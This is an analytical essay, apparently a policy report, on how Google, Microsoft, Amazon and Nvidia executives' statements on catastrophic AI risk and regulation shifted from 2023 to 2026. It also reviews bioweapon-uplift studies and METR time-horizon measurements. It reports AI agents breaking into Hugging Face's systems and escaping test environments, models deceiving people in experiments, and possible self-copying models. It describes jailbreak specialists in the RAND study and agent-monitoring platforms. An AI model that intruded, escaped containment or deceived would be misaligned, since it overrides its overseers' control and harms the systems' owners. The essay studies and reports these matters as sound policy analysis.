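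The companies got less than they wanted on preemption. The plan said the federal government should not direct AI funding to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but also should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Dinesh describes this as functionally enacting preemption. That overstates it, because a state could keep its law by accepting the loss of funding, while real preemption would stop the law from applying. The Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out.

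The result on export controls was mixed. Dinesh cites the plan's call for stronger enforcement as a case where Google, OpenAI and Meta lost to national security. Google had wanted the Diffusion rule loosened, but it had also asked for a better-equipped enforcement agency and new tools against smuggling, and the administration supplied something close to that. By the time of the plan, the Commerce Department had also announced that it would rescind the Diffusion rule. The plan did not address copyright, so AI Progress did not get the declaration of fair use it had requested in its letter.

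The administration kept more policy on the gravest risks than Vance's speech in Paris might have led people to expect. It wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate these systems for such risks with national security agencies. NIST would publish guidelines so that federal agencies could test systems themselves, and the Commerce Department would evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

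The plan also had a section on biosecurity, which would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences and verified their customers. Google hadn't asked for this. The measure would work whatever model a would-be attacker used, including a foreign one, because it acts on the purchase of materials rather than on the AI. But it would leave out buyers who take no federal money.

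Loss of control got the least attention in the plan. The plan included a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding how models reach their outputs, controlling AI systems and making them resist attack. The administration wanted this research because the military cannot rely on a system whose behavior nobody can predict. Researchers who fear that AI will escape human control want much of the same work done. But the administration did not describe loss of control as a danger to the public, and it did not require developers to pass any tests before releasing a model.

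### What became of the safety requests of 2023

Of the companies' 2023 safety positions, support for testing models for weapons and cyberattack risks survived best. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had promised this testing in July 2023, and in 2025 Google and Amazon asked the government to help them do it better. The idea of a government body with the skills to examine frontier models, the main practical result of the Bletchley summit, also survived, although Google now wanted each company to answer to a single government. Google also still wanted agreed thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protocols to keep models secure. The companies now justified all of these positions on national security grounds.

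The new wording probably helped the companies. After Vance's speech in Paris, an official who would ignore a request about safety might still act on one about biological weapons. The wording also narrowed the subject, because national security agencies look for enemies. It suits misuse by terrorists or foreign states better than accidental harm from an American system.

Calls for compulsory rules disappeared. Microsoft had earlier called for a licensing agency but now favored voluntary standards. Google told the administration that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. This was not a reversal for Google, which had opposed a single AI regulator in 2023. But Pichai also wrote that year that AI was too important not to regulate, and Google's 2025 filing contains no statement that emphatic.

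Google's filing contains no equivalent to testing for self-copying, the one 2023 promise that dealt directly with loss of control. Microsoft's reported requests do not include Smith's safety brakes. Governments at Bletchley had named two dangers, misuse and loss of control, but the companies raised only misuse in Washington in 2025.

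## Which executives changed their language and which did not

Google, Microsoft and Amazon wrote their 2025 filings as companies, so the filings cannot show whether any individual executive had changed his mind. Comparing each executive's statements from 2023 with his statements from 2025 and 2026 provides better evidence.

Two events shaped many of the later remarks. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that in September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claimed on social media that the people building AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down.

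### Google: Hassabis and Pichai

Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, was still warning about AI's dangers in 2025. He told *Time* that AI was a dual-use technology like nuclear energy and "could also be terribly destructive", and he called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous", according to the Future of Life Institute. In July 2025 Lex Fridman asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He would not give a number but said the probability was definitely not zero and probably not negligible.

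Hassabis's policy demands became tougher in 2026. In 2023 he wanted to begin with an international scientific panel like the IPCC. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if needed, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). FINRA is the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

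Under the plan described in Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026), the body could be federally supervised or self-regulating like FINRA. It would decide which models counted as frontier and coordinate tests with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would have to document their models, strengthen their cybersecurity, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

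Google opposed a single AI regulator in 2023, and in 2025 it told the Trump administration that governments should generally avoid "regulatory checkpoints". The new proposal was a large departure from that position, but the change would be smaller if Washington chose an industry-run body, because developers would have much more influence over it.

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Hassabis wrote that it "points towards the right path forward", as NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026) reported. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access. He also wanted companies to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Hassabis said the details needed work and linked the essay to his own proposal,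 but he did not commit Google to slowing down on its own.

Google may also have risked fairly little with the endorsement, since an industry-wide slowdown hurts the leading companies more than those behind them. Its flagship Gemini model had missed a planned June launch, and investors worried that the company was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*.

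Hassabis's beliefs changed most clearly on timing. Early in 2026 he thought AGI was three to five years away, and by the autumn he expected it in two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He didn't say that catastrophe had become more likely, and described the future as "not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana". At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, he called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet" and warned that incidents in the next couple of years could be major, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*.

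Pichai is harder to classify. In Paris in February 2025, he named missing out as perhaps the biggest risk, but he still worried about catastrophe. When Fridman asked him about p(doom) too, in June 2025, Pichai answered that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he thought people would unite more to prevent catastrophe as the risk rose.

That was a more open admission than his 2023 remark about a "spectrum of possibilities". His reason for optimism is less convincing. People unite against a danger when they can see it and have time to act, and Hassabis had warned in Paris that countries were cooperating less.

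The same difference appeared in the autumn of 2026, during a public argument about slowing down AI. Within days of Amodei's essay, Pichai promoted a Google post about AI in health, weather forecasting, learning and the economy. The post returned to the missed-opportunity framing by warning of "missed use", the failure to apply AI where it would help, according to The Tribune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant’s AI efforts*.

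In October a journalist asked Pichai whether AI agents that broke out of their test environments were a reason for concern. "I think it's reasonable to be worried," he replied, according to Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*. He said there were "clear gaps" in alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend. He wanted common industry standards and independent evaluators, similar to companies' accounting standards and outside auditors, and he expected regulation to "end up playing a role". He also said Google was far from the end state of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors.

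### Microsoft: Smith, Suleyman, Horvitz and Nadella

Smith's demands changed more than anyone else's. In 2023 he asked for federal licensing. On 3 January 2025 he argued in a Microsoft blog post, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, that the United States should not slow its companies with "heavy-handed regulations". That March, Microsoft told the White House that it favored voluntary standards.

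By October 2026 Smith wanted binding rules again. He told reporters in Dublin that AI agents should have safety brakes, that developers should test their models more thoroughly before release, and that companies should be legally required to report incidents, according to NDTV's *Act With Urgency*. He said companies must already tell customers when a security breach exposes their data, and should also have to tell people harmed by an AI agent.

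The next day Smith told the summit that the power of AI "has moved faster than the safety for it". Anthropic had just reported that small AI models might soon be able to copy themselves from one device to another, as computer worms do. "I don't want AI worms in my refrigerator," Smith said. In 2023 he had also used household and engineering examples to explain loss of control. He called 2026 a "sobering year" and told companies to get over their allergy to regulation, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

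The safety brakes in Smith's Dublin proposals came from Microsoft's 2023 blueprint, but press accounts of the proposals do not mention the blueprint's licensing agency. Smith had therefore returned to compulsory rules, though apparently not to the strictest one. He attributed the change to that year's incidents. He had no comparable event to cite when he softened his demands in 2025.

Suleyman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and then dismissed talk of existential risk as a distraction. In a November 2025 essay, as chief executive of Microsoft AI, he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as AI that would stay within limits, work on particular problems such as medicine, and remain under human control. He also asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would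 not go on developing a system that could escape its makers' control.

Suleyman gave loss of control more prominence in these remarks than in the 2023 interview where he complained about distraction. But he had just joined the race that worried him. Only a month earlier, Microsoft had renegotiated its promise to OpenAI not to build superintelligence, and a promise of restraint also helped to distinguish its new team from rivals. Under that promise of restraint, Microsoft itself decides when a system might escape control.

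In June 2025, Horvitz publicly disagreed with a ban on state AI laws that the Senate was considering. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for his employer, Microsoft, and for other large technology companies were pressing for the ban. Horvitz told a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that opposing all regulation would "hold us back", and that guidance and controls on reliability could help the field advance faster. He was worried about misinformation and about people using AI to create biological hazards.

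Horvitz had little to gain at Microsoft by saying this, so the remark is good evidence of what he thinks. It also fits with his signing the extinction statement two years earlier, though this time he argued for regulation on practical grounds and did not mention extinction.

Nadella had already softened his language by the middle of 2023, when he said he was "not at all worried" about AGI, four months after agreeing that runaway AI would be a real problem. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company's claim to have reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the test was whether the economy grew much faster. That view suited Microsoft, because a declaration of AGI would still have hurt it under its contract with OpenAI, but he may also be sincere.

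In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Nadella said the industry would lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI improved things like health and education. He was worried that AI would not be useful enough. He said this six months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how that incident affected him.

### Amazon: Jassy, Bezos and Zapolsky

The record is thinnest for Amazon. Jassy writes at length mainly to shareholders and staff, about customers, costs and products. His 2025 letter to shareholders, like his 2023 letter, was about what generative AI would do for Amazon's customers.

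In June 2025 Jassy told Amazon's employees that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Chief executives rarely like giving staff such news, so his prediction deserves more credence than his enthusiasm about AI. But it concerned only jobs, so it doesn't reveal his view of catastrophic risk.

Bezos kept emphasizing AI's benefits, but the risk he discussed changed from AI destroying people to investors losing money. In 2023 he told Fridman that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. At a technology conference in Turin in October 2025, he said the investment boom was a kind of industrial bubble but would still bring society enormous benefits.

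Zapolsky speaks to governments on Amazon's behalf, so his position can't be separated from the company's. Amazon's 2025 request for federal help with testing may reflect his own worries or only what a careful lawyer would advise.

### Nvidia: Huang

Huang said in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and nothing he has said since suggests that he has changed his mind. But his attacks on people who did worry became more frequent.

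In June 2025, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this, and in July Amodei called a similar accusation, that he wanted to control the whole industry, an "outrageous lie".

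Huang suggested that people who wanted safe AI should develop it in the open, instead of building it in a dark room and then telling everyone it was safe. The argument was mostly about jobs and who should be allowed to build powerful models, and extinction was a side issue until the following year.

In July 2026 Huang told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that "science fiction" should not drive policy (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Dally had also used the phrase "science fiction" in his 2023 Senate testimony. Huang went further on 18 September 2026, telling CBS that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and that there was "0% chance" it would be. He called the warnings "not grounded in science" and said new regulations were unnecessary because existing laws on product liability and unauthorized entry were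 enough.

Huang was answering Coxon's claim about the end of the decade, so his 0% applies only to 2030 and not to later decades. It is still a bold answer to a warning that AI *could* kill everyone, because an outcome can be very unlikely without being impossible. Huang also applied his demand for science unevenly. In October he told the journalist Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate of a 10% or greater risk was not scientific just because it came from a scientist. Hinton replied that nobody could calculate the risk of a technology that had never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). If Hinton is right, that undermines Huang's confident 0% as much as Hinton's own estimate.

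Huang also said the people who gave the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he did not know what their motives were. He then suggested one, saying that AI companies were not really asking for more laws but "to be relieved of the laws we do have", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

Huang's suspicion has some basis in antitrust law. Rivals who agree on how fast to develop their products may break that law, and Hindustan Times reported that it was unclear whether enforcers would allow it, so a developer that wanted to slow down together with its competitors might need an exemption. But Huang was talking about liability for harm, and letting outside evaluators into a company would make it easier to prove that it had been careless. His accusation also doesn't explain Coxon, who had left Anthropic, or Hinton, who had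 left Google.

Nvidia profits when AI develops quickly, and CBS asked Huang why Americans should trust him on safety. He answered that Nvidia's success depended on its customers deploying AI safely. That is partly true, since a disaster could lead to regulation that reduces demand for chips. That risk gives Nvidia a reason to prevent accidents, but not to admit that a catastrophe is possible.

Huang accepted that safety should limit what companies release and how fast they move. "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen," he told CBS. "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." He had also stressed minimizing harm on a podcast in 2025, according to Whiteside's *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*, so the concession was not new. It also didn't include a standard that products must meet or anyone outside the company to apply one.

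Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, presents Huang's September remarks as a hardening, because in August he had said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. His tone did harden, but the two remarks are compatible, since a company can lose control of its agents without endangering humanity. Huang was willing to blame companies for losing control. In October he told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the attack on Hugging Face was "unacceptable" and that OpenAI's agents had had no containment and no monitoring (*Nvidia-Chef Huang nennt KI-Warnungen lächerlich*, 2026).

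On 28 September Nvidia released a platform to keep AI agents within their permissions. One part confines an agent and restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. Another runs on separate Nvidia processors, monitors the agent and can stop it within milliseconds. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the breach at Hugging Face. The claim was an advertisement, but it follows from Huang's belief that loss of control is an engineering problem.

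Huang repeated the argument in Europe in October. In London he told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" and that he would accept no cybersecurity incidents. Anyone who believed the technology would end civilization "really ought to stop working on it", he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. In Berlin on 22 October he called for "responsible optimism" and said that anyone who knew they would cause harm had to stop at once, according to Newsbeast's *Δεν είναι αλήθεια ότι η AI θα είναι το τέλος* (2026).

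Nvidia announced Huang's resignation three weeks later, for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Whiteside has since reported that he is chief executive again.

### The ten compared

The last column separates changes in belief, emphasis and policy demand. A dash means that the judgment rests on the other years.

| Person | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis (Google) | Signed the extinction statement; wanted a body like the IPCC | Chance of catastrophe not zero; wanted international rules | AGI in two to three years; US standards body; backed a slowdown | Policy demand, which became tougher; belief about timing |
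| Pichai (Google) | Humanity could at some point lose control | "Missing out" in Paris; risk "pretty high" on a podcast | "Missed use" in a company post; "reasonable to be worried" in an interview | Emphasis, which varied with the occasion |
| Smith (Microsoft) | Federal licensing and safety brakes | Against "heavy-handed regulations" | Safety brakes, compulsory incident reports, new laws | Policy demand, twice |
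| Suleyman (Inflection, then Microsoft) | Signed the statement; called existential risk a distraction | Superintelligence only under human control | — | Emphasis, toward loss of control |
| Horvitz (Microsoft) | Signed the statement | Criticized the planned ban on state AI laws | — | No clear change |
| Nadella (Microsoft) | Runaway AI a real problem, then "not at all worried" about AGI | AGI claims are "benchmark hacking" | AI must earn "social permission" | Emphasis, mostly within 2023 |
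| Jassy (Amazon) | AI a "big deal" for customers | AI will reduce Amazon's corporate workforce | — | Unknown for catastrophic risk |
| Bezos (Amazon) | AI more likely to save people than destroy them | A bubble with enormous benefits | — | No clear change |
| Zapolsky (Amazon) | — | Known only through Amazon's positions | — | Unknown |
| Huang (Nvidia) | Never worried | Attacked Amodei's warnings | 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 | Emphasis, toward open attack |

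Three of the ten executives signed the extinction statement, and none of them has withdrawn their signature or said the danger turned out to be smaller. The table contains no evidence that executives softened their language because they had become less afraid. However, the sample is small, and an executive who had stopped worrying would have little reason to say so.

### Company, job or audience

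An executive's company predicts whether they will dismiss the danger outright. Nvidia's leaders did so in 2023 and were still doing so in 2026. None of the Google or Microsoft executives in the table has put the risk at zero, and Amazon's have mostly said little about it. But executives at the same company still talked about the risk differently, as Pichai and Hassabis did at Google and Smith and Horvitz did at Microsoft.

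Pichai's statements about AI risk vary with his audience more than Huang's or Hassabis's do. Pichai stresses benefits when he or Google chooses the subject, and admits danger when an interviewer asks about it, as he did in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Huang gave much the same message to American television viewers, a German newspaper and a press conference in Berlin. Hassabis likewise spoke about danger to reporters, podcast listeners and the industry summit in Dublin.

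The executives' jobs explain some of the remaining differences. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders did not. Hassabis and Horvitz, who are scientists, kept much the same position in 2025, while Smith, who deals with governments, changed his. One exception is Dally, a chief scientist who called uncontrollable AGI science fiction.

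Hassabis also changed jobs. In July 2026, while still chief executive of Google DeepMind, he proposed a body with the power to slow the industry. On 5 August he became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few people reporting to him, and five weeks later he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The move may have let him speak more freely, but he had made the July proposal before it.

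## Whether the technical evidence of 2023 to 2025 justified softer language

The danger may have turned out to be smaller than the signers of the extinction statement feared, though none of the executives among them has said so. Leaders at Google and Microsoft could have had sound technical reasons to talk less about catastrophe without stating them. So it matters whether researchers' findings between May 2023 and July 2025 should have lowered or raised a reasonable estimate of catastrophic risk.

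The 2023 warnings were mostly about models that nobody had built yet, so showing that the models of 2023 were harmless could not refute them. It is more useful to know how far the existing models were from being dangerous and how quickly developers were closing that gap.

### Chatbots and biological weapons in early 2024

In January 2024 RAND, an American research organization, and OpenAI each published an experiment on misuse risk that gave some grounds for relief.

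*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND experiment, in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and planned a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two had both the internet and a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and a plan had to be good in both fields to score well.

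Plans made with a chatbot averaged 3.30, below the 3.52 for plans made without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No team wrote a plan accurate and detailed enough to use.

But twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. RAND's published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the chatbots could have improved the average plan by as much as three-quarters of a point. The choice of people seems to have mattered more than the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added a team of specialists in getting chatbots to answer forbidden questions, and it earned the highest score, 5.24, though fewer experts marked its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. The team also got its biology mainly from careful reading of published research.

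For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. It randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half GPT-4 as well. The biologists given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants had up to five hours for five tasks, which ran from the first idea for a weapon to its release.

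GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift". It also admitted that a study of this size could detect only very large effects, and it warned against relying on statistical significance alone. That warning is sensible because the usual threshold is meant to prevent false positives, and missing real help with a biological weapon would be worse than a false positive.

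Both experiments covered only planning and information. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its results when it concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the study itself, writing that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. The two studies were reassuring about GPT-4 but provided much less evidence about the next model.

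### Slowing returns and the absence of a catastrophe

Late in 2024 the press reported that developers were getting smaller gains from scaling, the practice of training models with more data and computing power. Scaling had produced most of the recent progress, so if it was failing, dangerous models were probably further away than people had feared. This was the period's best technical reason to worry less about the near future.

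The technical case for softer language lost much of its force at the end of 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), commissioned by governments at Bletchley and written by 96 experts, was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio, who chaired the group, added a note that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently.

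OpenAI had achieved this partly through inference scaling, which lets the model do more computing while it works on each problem. The press reports could therefore be right about training but still be a poor guide to progress. Bengio thought the results were evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate. He also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI had information about what o3 could do in the real world.

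The world also got through these two years without an AI catastrophe, which is weak evidence of safety. Someone who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, spread evenly over the next twenty years, should have lowered that estimate to about 9% by 2025. Someone who had expected most of the danger by 2025 should have lowered it far more, but the signatories of the extinction statement gave no date, and Smith had said in 2023 that AI more powerful than people would take years, if not decades.

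### What the newer models could do

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made earlier results on biological weapons less reassuring. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts preferred o1's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with doctorates 72% of the time, and found details in o1's plans that they could not find online. On questions about how to release a biological weapon, o1 got 80% right, while GPT-4o, released four months earlier, got 15%.

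OpenAI raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model, o1, from "low" to "medium". But it did the testing itself and did not check whether o1 helped novices. A novice with a good plan still needs materials and practical skill, and no one had yet published a test of whether chatbots helped beginners at the laboratory bench. Researchers knew about this gap, and *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing since July 2024 how GPT-4o could help people with standard biological experiments.

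The evidence on loss of control had changed less. The *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement among experts that existing AI could not escape human control. They disagreed about the next several years, with some considering loss of control implausible and others likely. The report described modest progress in abilities an AI system would need to escape control, such as planning on its own and breaking into computer systems. Researchers had also seen models deceive people, mostly in artificial experiments.

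Better evidence on how fast AI systems were learning to work alone came in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and estimated how long the rest would take. The tasks ranged from a second to 30 hours. They then had each AI model try each task about eight times.

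To turn the results into one number per model, the METR researchers assumed that a model's chance of success, *p*, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* increases, and σ converts any number into a probability. METR calls *h* the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

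GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In a later version of the paper, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Across the period, the horizon doubled about every seven months. If that continued, then between mid-2028 and mid-2031 AI would become able to complete tasks that take a person a month.

This measures ability rather than danger, and it has limits. A 50% success rate is too low for most purposes, and the horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter. Models also did worse on messy tasks without clear feedback. But the trend did not flatten on those tasks, and an AI system would need to complete long tasks unaided to cause most kinds of loss of control. The signatories of 2023 had not said when their fears might come true, and Kwa and colleagues gave a rough date for an ability that would make some of those fears more plausible.

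### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. They were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent theft of the model. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic explained that its policy required such measures unless it had determined that a model was far enough below a danger threshold. It defined that threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying these weapons.

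In a passage of the announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic wrote that it could not clearly rule out the danger for Claude Opus 4, though it had done so for every previous model. It did not claim that the model had reached the threshold. Some time earlier, it had decided to apply these safeguards to its next top model whether or not they turned out to be necessary, partly to get practice. The date of the safeguards is therefore not a reliable sign of when the danger rose. Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger is better evidence, because it depended on test results.

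In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the product as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending others to experts for review. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without such safeguards.

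Google reported in its 2025 documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an internal early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

Taking precautions doesn't prove that a product is dangerous, and a developer may not mind if people conclude that its product is powerful. Still, these warnings came from companies with money at stake, and refusing to answer customers' questions makes a product less useful to them. Two of the three warnings came from laboratories that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had backed.

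### Which way the balance had moved by early 2025

When Pichai spoke in Paris in February 2025, the evidence for a lower estimate of catastrophic risk was two small experiments on models from 2023, reports of slowing returns that o3 had already made doubtful, and two years without a disaster. The evidence against it included o1's results on biological weapons, OpenAI's higher risk rating, and o3 itself. DeepSeek's new model also suggested that such reasoning would become cheaper. The METR paper and the precautions at Anthropic and OpenAI came too late to influence the speech.

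A reasonable estimate of misuse risk should therefore have risen somewhat between May 2023 and February 2025. The size of the increase is hard to judge because it depended so much on whether good test answers would help a beginner in a laboratory. The estimate of loss-of-control risk should have stayed about the same or risen slightly. Someone who was very worried about GPT-4 in 2023 could reasonably have become calmer about that model. But none of these findings gave a good reason to be much calmer about frontier models in general, and the events of the next five months made such calm even harder to justify.

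The best evidence in early 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, was also easy for the executives to find. It came out less than two weeks before Pichai's speech, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft had both reviewed it.

### Whether any executive cited evidence

If new findings had changed the executives' minds, they would probably have mentioned those findings, since research showing that AI was safer than people had feared would have helped a company argue against regulation.

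Google did not cite research such as the RAND and OpenAI experiments in Pichai's Paris speech or in its March 2025 filing, the two documents where its shift is clearest. Those experiments were more than a year old by then, so Google could have used them.

Nadella came closest to a technical argument when he dismissed claims of AGI as "benchmark hacking" and proposed economic growth as the measure instead. He had a point about benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that it did much worse under other test conditions, and that some lawyers who relied on it faced professional consequences. But AI could help someone make a weapon without first transforming the economy. Nadella was also answering a question about how advanced AI was rather than how dangerous it was.

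At Microsoft, Crampton did cite research when she recommended the *International AI Safety Report* after the Paris summit, but she was arguing for more attention to risk. Huang dismissed the danger in 2023, before any of these experiments, and later called extinction warnings unscientific.

Executives may have seen reassuring results in private, but they would have had a strong incentive to publish them, and Google's researchers were meanwhile adding deceptive alignment to their safety framework. The evidence had not become clearly more reassuring, and the executives did not cite it, so new evidence does not explain the softer language.

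### What can be said for the executives

The executives still have a defense that does not depend on the danger having fallen.

The early models proved manageable. Some of RAND's role-playing attackers went back to searching the web because their chatbot refused so many questions. The *International AI Safety Report* says developers had also used human feedback to substantially reduce some kinds of bad behavior, such as offensive answers. Anthropic later found its stricter protections practical to run, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An executive who had worried in 2023 that nobody would know how to make such models safe enough to sell had some reason to feel better by 2025. But the models were manageable partly because companies had worried about them and spent money on safeguards, which weakens the case for softer language.

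The second part of the defense is that how much a leader talks about danger can reasonably depend on AI's benefits as well as its risks. By 2025 AI could do far more useful work than in 2023, and using a model of a given ability had become much cheaper. If the benefits had grown faster than the risks, an executive could spend more of a speech on benefits even if he thought the risks had grown too. Companies had also begun to address severe risks in safety frameworks and technical documents, which suit the subject better than a keynote does.

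The *International AI Safety Report* also described an "evidence dilemma" that gives some support to caution about regulation. Governments that act early, on little evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules. If they wait, they may be unprepared for a sudden jump in what AI can do. An executive could honestly have given more weight in 2025 than in 2023 to the risk of acting too early.

This is a good defense of Pichai's praise for AI's benefits but a weaker one of his ranking of the risks, because whether missing out could be the biggest risk depends on how large the other risks are. It doesn't support Google's complaint about "disproportionate" attention, since judging proportion requires some estimate of the danger. Microsoft's decision to stop asking for licenses is an intermediate case. The company could have believed that the risk was as high as ever and that voluntary standards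 would now deal with it better, but no finding from the period showed that they would.

### What researchers learned in 2026

The most reassuring result came after the companies had changed their tone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reported on a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, the largest and longest of its kind. Access to chatbots did not significantly help novices complete complex biological tasks. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because skills such as keeping a sample sterile are easier to learn by watching someone.

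The trial used chatbots from mid-2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI were adding their safeguards. For beginners doing lab work, those safeguards may therefore have come earlier than necessary. The researchers warned that more skilled novices might have gained more from the chatbots. They also thought that written tests, the basis for much of the alarm, might overestimate how much chatbots help untrained people.

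*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, tested novices on biology problems at a computer. Chatbots raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling their odds of a correct answer. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with chatbots scored 0.277, while those with only the internet scored 0.051. The two studies are compatible because chatbots apparently gave beginners much better answers but not the hands-on skill to use them.

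Other researchers doubt that practical skill is much of a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND on 31 December 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments had relied too heavily on this barrier and created a false sense of security. They put questions to three models from 2024 and concluded that these could already guide a motivated person through work relevant to biological weapons. Their evidence was a set of conversations that they judged themselves, so it shows that the models gave instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them. The laboratory trial is better evidence of what beginners can do. It is less informative about trained people, who gained more from GPT-4 than students did in OpenAI's study.

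METR's measurements also pointed to faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The measurements had become less precise because the best models could complete most of the tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR disclosed that correcting one mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is a little more than a month of progress at the tenfold rate. A statistical critique, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), questioned what the measure was meant to estimate and how useful it was for judging AI's abilities.

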